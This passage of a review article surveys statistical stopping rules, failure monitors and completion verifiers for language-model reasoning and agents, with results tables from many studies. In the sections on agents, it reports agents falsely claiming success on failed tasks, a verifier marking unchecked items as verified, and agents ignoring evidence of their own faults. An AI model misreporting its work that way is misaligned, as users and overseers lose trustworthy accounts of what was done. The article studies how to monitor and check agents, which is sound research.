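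The second rule, maxwise, needs neither assumption. Its score is the number of phrases divided by the number of tokens so far. The rule sets its threshold from the highest score in each past well-posed run, as *E-valuator* does with its ratios.

Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on one set of school problems and tested them on four other sets, averaging the results over 12 models. They also tried a calibrated limit on length.

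| Test questions | Length limit: false alarms, power | Renewal rule: false alarms, power | Maxwise rule: false alarms, power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 4.5%, 32% | 3.8%, 70% | 5.4%, 71% |
| UMWP | 0.6%, 9% | 2.9%, 47% | 5.5%, 49% |
| MiP | 20.7%, 62% | 1.1%, 71% | 3.2%, 73% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 12.9%, 40% | 0.8%, 66% | 2.6%, 75% |

On unanswerable questions, the renewal rule saved 38% to 63% of the tokens and the maxwise rule saved 41% to 70%. A rule could lower accuracy on well-posed questions by at most its false alarm rate, since a refused question gets no answer. Both rules had low power on UMWP because many runs ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

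A length limit did almost as well as CURA on desktop tasks but was clearly worse here. Its threshold depends on how long the model normally reasons, which varied between question sets. The share of phrases expressing doubt varied much less, but this measure misses any doubt the model doesn't write down. The results also cover only questions with missing or inconsistent information, not clear questions that are too hard for the model.

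### CUSUM on the entropy of the answer

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat settling as a change partway through a run. Every 128 tokens, they make the model state an answer and measure its entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words and low when it is nearly certain. In their averaged data, entropy stays high while the model explores, then drops sharply. Accuracy rises at the same point, from under 20% to over 60%.

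Xu and colleagues used 100 past runs to estimate the distributions of entropy before and after the drop. Their monitor is an ordinary CUSUM on the log ratio of these two distributions, and it stops the run when the sum reaches a threshold h. A false alarm stops the model while it is still exploring.

Successive readings are far from independent, since each is based on nearly the same text as the last. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that CUSUM-type methods can still find a change in dependent data, but it doesn't cover how often these methods stop too early. The thresholds the team chose by experiment range from 35 to 125 depending on the model, far above what the theory for independent data would suggest. Under that theory, the average time to a false alarm at a threshold of 35 is more than 10¹⁵ readings.

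These high thresholds also limit the saving from stopping early. By the usual approximation, they delay stopping until 40 to 95 readings after the drop, or about 5,000 to 12,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues chose them because answers keep improving for about 20 readings after the drop.

They tested three models on two years of AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
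|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 64.3% | 13,814 |
| CUSUM | 63.1% | 12,413 |
| DEER (stops when confidence is high) | 59.8% | 12,558 |
| Dynasor (stops when answers repeat) | 58.7% | 12,608 |

The paper reports a saving of 11.1%, but that figure is for one model, and the saving based on the averages is 10%. In a separate timing test, total running time fell by 17%, so the extra answers didn't cancel the gain.

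Accumulating evidence helped most when the model's entropy fluctuated. In 63% of one model's runs on AIME 2025, the entropy fell and then rose again at least once. On these runs, CUSUM lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, while DEER, which can stop at the first brief dip in entropy, lost 14.6.

Like CES, CUSUM detects whether an answer has settled, not whether it is correct. In the same model's AIME 2025 runs that settled on a right answer, CUSUM kept 95.7% of those answers and used 13% fewer tokens. In runs that settled on a wrong answer, it used 20% fewer tokens but did not correct the answer. The thresholds also transferred unevenly to other tasks. Applying Qwen3-4B's threshold to programming problems saved 10% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 86.6%.

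### Wald's test in multi-agent debate

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Most systems fix the number of rounds in advance. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses Wald's test to decide when to stop. After each round, a judge model scores the answers' agreement from 0 to 1, and the test takes that score as its next observation. Both error targets are 5%, which puts Wald's boundaries for the likelihood ratio at 19 and 1/19. If the ratio has reached neither after eight rounds, the debate ends.

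The observations can't be independent, because the models have read the previous round. Morandi simulated the effect of this dependence with invented score distributions. The two error rates were 1.5% and 1.7% with independent scores, but rose to 6.5% and 7.2%, moderately above the target, with a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds.

The real test used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 multiple-choice questions (MMLU). For each benchmark, Morandi used 40 other questions to estimate how the judge scores debates that end in a right answer and those that end in a wrong one.

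| Rule | GSM8K: accuracy, model calls | MMLU: accuracy, model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One round and a majority vote | 99.0%, 3 | 94.4%, 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0%, 15 | 93.8%, 15 |
| Wald's test | 97.0%, 4.06 | 94.2%, 32 |

On GSM8K, Wald's test used 73% fewer calls than five rounds of debate. But a simple vote used even fewer and was at least as accurate, so debate had no benefit for a stopping rule to preserve. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant.

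On MMLU, the test reached no decision on 99.5% of the questions and ran to the eight-round limit, at about twice the cost of five rounds. The models agreed just as strongly on wrong answers as on right ones, so the judge's scores carried almost no information and the likelihood ratio had no drift. Morandi recommends checking during calibration, before launch, whether the two estimated distributions are nearly the same, because if they are, the test will only add cost.

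The calibration on GSM8K was fragile as well. If debates on GSM8K reach the right answer 99% of the time, 40 questions should produce fewer than one wrong debate on average. The estimated distribution for wrong debates therefore probably rests on one or two examples. It was so extreme that a single score of 1.00 gave a log likelihood ratio of 267, about 90 times the upper boundary.

### Sampling the same question repeatedly

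Independence is much more plausible with self-consistency, in which a developer asks a model the same question several times from scratch and takes the most frequent answer. Each observation is the final answer of a new run, and runs on the same question are independent by design. The null hypothesis is that the most frequent answer so far isn't the model's most likely one. A developer who stops too soon returns a less likely answer, and one who stops late wastes complete runs.

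With only two possible answers, the best rule is a form of Wald's test that stops when one answer is far enough ahead. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, give the required lead as

ln[(1 − δ)/δ] / ln[p/(1 − p)], rounded up,

where p is the probability of the more likely answer and δ is the permitted error. For δ = 5%, the lead must be four answers if p is 70%, but only two if p is 90%. *ConSol* (2025) also applies Wald's test to repeated answers.

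With more possible answers, it becomes hard to calculate the probability that the leader is the most likely answer. Huang and colleagues prove that when the answer probabilities are known and δ is very small, a rule that tracks only three counts (the leader, the runner-up and everything else combined) stops about as quickly as one that tracks every answer separately.

Their rule also uses prior information, learned from how the model's answers were distributed on other questions. They compared it with a common rule that uses no prior information and stops when the leading answer's probability under a Beta distribution is high enough. The results below are for commonsense questions, with a 99% target for finding the most frequent answer.

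| Model | Beta rule: samples, accuracy | Learned prior: samples, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 8.0, 87.6% | 6.2, 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6, 86.0% | 5.1, 85.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 12.0, 90.0% | 9.1, 89.3% |

The learned prior reduced the number of samples by 23% to 32% with little change in accuracy. But the experiment simulated new answers by drawing at random from 40 stored answers per question, which guarantees that the samples are independent. Samples from a live system might not be, for example if the provider updates the model between them.

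The target holds only on average over questions like those used for the prior. At a 95% target, the rule stopped after one sample on every question for two of the models. It still found the most frequent answer 95% to 97% of the time because most questions were easy, but on a hard question a single sample could be little better than a guess.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that the Beta rule doesn't reliably control its error either. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, the most likely answer had a probability of 50%. With a 70% target, the Beta rule always stopped after one sample, so it was right only 50% of the time. With a 99% target, it was right almost every time but needed 44 samples, compared with 18 for the rule that was given the probabilities. *Strategic Self-Consistency* also describes a martingale rule that limits the error but can be too cautious for realistic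 sampling budgets.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to show that an answer has a probability above 50%, a stricter condition than being the most frequent answer. A separate model's rating of the answers affects only the size of the bets, so a bad rating can delay stopping but can't break the guarantee. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) lists an earlier method with the same target and another, CITE, that tests whether a chosen answer is the single most likely one.

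All these guarantees concern the answer the model is most likely to give, which may be wrong, and more sampling can't fix that. On the commonsense questions, the most frequent answer was right 87.6% of the time, and the right answer was among the two most frequent 93.3% of the time. Independent observations also take a lot of computation for a long-running agent, because each one requires another complete run.

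## How agents stop unaided, and what an alarm changes

A deployer needs a stopping rule only if agents don't stop well on their own. Several recent studies have examined agents with no statistical stopping rule. Others have tested whether acting on an alarm improves results, since limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Agents that keep using a source they call useless

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents questions that require two facts from a small set of documents. Each agent could take up to eight actions, each a search, a lookup or a final answer. In some runs, the search tool silently returned paragraphs from other questions throughout the run, for only the first one to three results, or from the third result on. The researchers also asked the model, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was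 useful.

The models called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time but rarely acted on this judgment. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Stopping would often have helped. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions, but left alone it answered only one of them.

To find out what triggers a stop, Zhang and colleagues compared runs in which the agent had judged every result useless with runs, at the same step, in which it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. An agent that stops because useless results accumulate should answer more often in the runs with no useful results, while one that stops based only on the number of steps taken should answer equally often in both. Without help, the four open models answered 2 to 11 percentage points less often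 when they had judged every result useless.

Changing the prompt mostly changed when the agents stopped:

- With permission to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier. But when the source recovered after three failures, it answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.
- With a stated budget of eight actions, the three smallest models answered mostly on the last action. When the budget doubled, they waited until the sixteenth, with about twice as many tool calls and no more correct answers.
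- With an instruction to answer after five useless results in a row, only two of the four open models followed the rule, and only partly.

The researchers then enforced that rule in the harness. After the fifth useless result, the agent could only answer. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the stopping point no longer depended on the budget. Several models succeeded at least as often with a stated budget, but they used every available call on a failing source.

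The enforced rule resembles a change detector, because one useful result resets the count, but its false alarm rate on real tools is unknown. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold on 100 development questions, and their temporary failures never lasted more than three results. A real source might return six failed results and then recover. The findings may also be less relevant to stronger models, since Claude Sonnet 5 partly based its decision to stop on the evidence without help.

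### Claims of success on failed tasks

An agent may also stop by announcing that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks the final state of the database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success, 753 ended with an admission of failure or a handoff, and the rest were unclear. False claims of success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the state. Because only one domain had this extra check, the study can't show that it caused the lower rate.

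These figures are shares of failed runs. About 6% of all runs ended with a false claim of success, so if nearly every successful run claimed success, about 93% of all success claims were true. The rate of false claims depends heavily on the agent. CURA's desktop agent, for example, claimed success in most of its failed runs.

Advani found a similar pattern on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database. Of the 1,879 failures with a recorded status, the agents had marked 75.8% as "success". This figure covers only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail", and they ran on older models such as GPT-4o.

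Language models were poor judges of these claims. None of the five judge models exceeded an AUC of 0.65 on tau2-bench with any of the prompts tested, even when given the full task specification. They tended to judge claims true when the closing message was confident. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false claims. Half of its alarms were wrong, so it flagged about 5% of successful runs.

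Advani also reports that the classifier caught four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge at the same flagging rate, but this comparison is unfair. The published figures imply that false claims made up 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs could catch at most about a fifth of the false claims. This difference doesn't affect the gap in AUC. On AppWorld, however, the classifier's AUC of 0.95 is for separating failed runs that claimed success from those that admitted failure, and the recorded status already shows which runs claimed success.

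### Faults that agents notice but do not remove

In 68 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the record contained evidence against the first mistake before the agents reached a wrong answer. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

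An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the faulty state and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused a loop, so the loop returned in another form.

No response worked partly because the study included only failed runs, and a run whose agents removed the fault would probably have succeeded. The study therefore shows how responses fail, but not how often. The annotator was a language model, and the researchers report no figures for agreement between human annotators. In 59% of the 88 runs where a human had labelled the decisive mistake, the model placed the origin of the fault within one step of that label.

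The annotations also suggest that rewinding would not always work. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

### Accurate predictions that lower success

An outside monitor can raise an alarm when agents ignore the evidence, but its interruptions can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again, or added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

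The researchers tested both responses, each with and without a correction to the predicted probabilities. The table compares success without intervention to success under the best of these four versions.

| Model | HotpotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
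| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

If p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins, then

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

Intervention therefore helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which put the break-even failure rate at 82%. The actual failure rate, p, was 89%, so intervention looked worthwhile, and the full test confirmed a small gain. The formula only restates the net effect in terms of these rates, so such a pilot is in effect a small trial of the agent with and without intervention. The estimate of d was rough because only about 11% of the pilot runs succeeded without help.

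A false alarm guarantee limits the damage because an alarm can't harm a healthy run it doesn't interrupt. Apart from chance variation between runs, d can't exceed the false alarm rate. For MiniMax on HotpotQA, a 5% limit would have capped the loss at 3.2 points. The actual loss was 25.5 points, so the monitor must have interrupted at least 40% of the runs that would have succeeded. Its high AUC on individual predictions didn't prevent this, because the monitor applied a fixed threshold at every step and nothing limited false alarms over the whole run.

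However, the guarantee does not cover r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even if the monitor intervened only in runs that would fail, undoing actions would gain 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. A complete second run of each task, with a perfect judge choosing the better result, would gain 7 to 11 points. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct answer.

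### Halting, restarting and rewinding

Halting a run without replacing it can't raise the success rate, so its benefit is the computation it saves. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) question how much those savings depend on skill at predicting which runs will fail. They analysed 147,002 recorded coding runs, which included repeated attempts at many of the tasks. After 20,000 tokens, none of their predictors could tell successful from failed attempts at the same task better than chance.

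The predictors did slightly better across different tasks, because some tasks are harder than others. Srinivasan and colleagues slightly overstate this when they conclude that halting at this point only filters out hard tasks, which a deployer could do without running the agent. In their main dataset, the AUC across tasks was 0.57 using the task description alone and 0.61 with the first 20,000 tokens, so the early steps did add some information about difficulty.

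Srinivasan and colleagues also simulated restarting from scratch, with both attempts sharing one token limit. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the run continue was at least as good as restarting on both success and cost, and better on one of them. With a 75,000-token limit, one agent solved 28.7% of tasks when left alone and 20.7% when the monitor restarted the lowest-scoring half of runs. A restart at 20,000 tokens leaves only 55,000 for the new attempt, which has to explore the code again. The predictors were simple, and the researchers note that monitors with access to a model's internal activations might do better.

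In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, the restarted agent gets a fresh budget and no transcript of the old run, but it can inspect, apply or discard the code changes from that run. The monitor waits for any edit in progress to settle before it stops the agent. The figures below are calculated from the published rates for Qwen3.6-27B, with the target false alarm rate set at 25%.

| Per 1,000 runs | Restart from scratch | Restart with earlier edits |
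|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 228 | 228 |
| Of these, rescued | 46 | 66 |
| Successful runs stopped | 160 | 160 |
| Of these, lost | 44 | 14 |
| Net gain in successes | 2 | 52 |
| Extra tokens | 18% | 44% |

The alarms are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from how the agent's run is handled after an alarm. Keeping the edits lets more failing runs succeed, but most of its advantage comes from causing fewer failures in runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

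The agent can also return to an earlier point in the same run. *AgentRewind* (2026) tests this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Rewinding did better than continuing after feedback on the work, which succeeded on 78.7% of tasks, and better than restarting with lessons from the first attempt, which succeeded on 70.8%.

### Handing over to a stronger model or a person

Calling in a stronger model, as CURA's alarm did, can rescue some failing runs. But other experiments suggest that a stronger model that takes over the whole run does worse than its own success rate would imply. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger model that took over with the full transcript recovered only 47% of the quality gap between two Claude models and 36% of the gap between two GPT models. Dropping the weaker model's transcript improved the results.

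The alarm may also flag runs that an intervention is less likely to repair. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) tests a rule that hands a task to a stronger model when the weaker one ends with a visible problem, such as an unresolved tool error or no answer. The rule caught 11% of the weaker model's failures, and the stronger model repaired 22–23% of those, or about 2.5% of all failures. The stronger model would have repaired 32–45% of the failures the rule missed, because the rule tended to select the hardest questions. *LEASH* (2026), a method for handing over computer tasks, has the same limitation because its score estimates the risk that the weaker agent will fail, not how much the stronger one would help.

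Advice from a stronger model can also make a capable agent less successful. In a comparison in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, guidance from Claude Sonnet 4 raised the success rate by 4.2 points for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B but lowered it by 3.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B.

If an alarm pauses the run to ask a person, the run can resume where it stopped, so a false alarm mainly takes up the person's time and causes some delay. A lower alarm threshold is therefore reasonable, especially before an irreversible action. Leaving the agent to decide when to ask is less predictable. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the implicit thresholds at which models escalated a decision differed by 25 percentage points between two Qwen models and by 38 between two GPT-5 models. With an outside alarm, the deployer can set the threshold. But neither *The Intervention Paradox* nor *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tested human help,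 so it's unclear from their results whether asking a person would work better than restarting.

### Repair after a specific check

A statistical alarm usually doesn't identify the error for the agent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compares its CUSUM monitor with programs that check for particular errors. With a 5% false-alarm allowance, the monitor detected 57% of a small Qwen model's failures on long research tasks and 38% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures on the same tasks. Gemini's runs tended to end sooner after going wrong. The monitor detected only 4.8% of failures on an outside benchmark, AFTraj-2K.

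In another set of 120 runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 correct runs, or 17%. One program recomputed the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the correct runs. On 120 later runs, the unchanged programs caught 93% and again raised no false alarms.

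In the repair experiment, the agent resumed 55 failed runs from the last step at which it had gathered facts. A plain retry succeeded in 16% of them. Telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%, and also giving it the recomputed values did no better, at 36%. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised success from 52% to 73%. It ruined no correct runs because the programs had not flagged any.

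The program checks triggered these repairs, not the statistical monitor. In a separate test with deliberately introduced faults, every alarm from the monitor led to a repair attempt. Retrying fixed only runs that had drifted from their goal, and it worked in four of five such cases. When a tool was broken, the retry got the same bad result. The alarm did help with loops, ending them at step 10 instead of step 30.

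### Finishing only with checked evidence

The same kind of check can decide when an agent may finish. In the method described by Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, the agent must submit a certificate that a program can verify. The method has three parts:

- a contract, fixed before the run, that lists the required answers, the permitted calculations and the items and dates that the evidence must cover
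- a ledger that records the tool results
- the agent's certificate, which links each answer to entries in the ledger and names the calculation used.

The verifier first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and ledger and that no required answer is missing. It then checks that every cited result exists, came from a successful call and covers the right items and dates. If the task is to report March sales, for example, a certificate based on April figures fails. Finally, the verifier repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the run continues.

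Liu tested the verifier on 288 recorded situations in which the agent should not yet have finished, and on 36 correct cases. The verifier accepted all 36 correct cases and none of the 288 others, while an existing completion check accepted 252 of the 288. But Liu had designed the faults around the requirements that the verifier checks, so a good result was likely.

In a live test with 22 synthetic tasks, each run three times from an unfinished state, the verifier allowed no unsupported endings in 66 runs, while the existing controller allowed 40. A language model that read the whole record allowed 18 and also blocked 21 of 66 finished runs from ending. Across all 132 runs from unfinished and finished states, agents using the verifier completed 97 with supported answers, compared with 92 for the controller, but used about 4,650 more tokens per run.

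Such a verifier can replace a statistical test of whether the work is finished if a program can check everything that completion requires. In the SentinelBench tests, for example, a verifier that required a record of the event could have stopped GPT-5.4 from reporting one that had not happened. Repeated checks don't inflate the error rate in the usual way, because the same certificate and ledger always give the same result. If the contract has a gap, though, each new certificate is another chance for unfinished work to pass. The rule that ended a coding run after its tests passed twice had such a gap, because some patches that passed still needed work.

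Liu states that the certificate shows only that the recorded evidence supports the answer. If a tool returned a false figure, the verifier will accept an answer based on it. Many tasks, such as writing a persuasive report or finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault, also have no complete contract.

A certificate can't replace a test for whether a run will fail. A rejected certificate means only that the agent hasn't yet shown that the work is complete. An agent with an impossible task could keep submitting certificates indefinitely, so the deployer still needs a step limit or a sequential test to decide when to give up. The verifier also acts only when the agent tries to finish, which is too late to prevent a harmful action earlier in the run.
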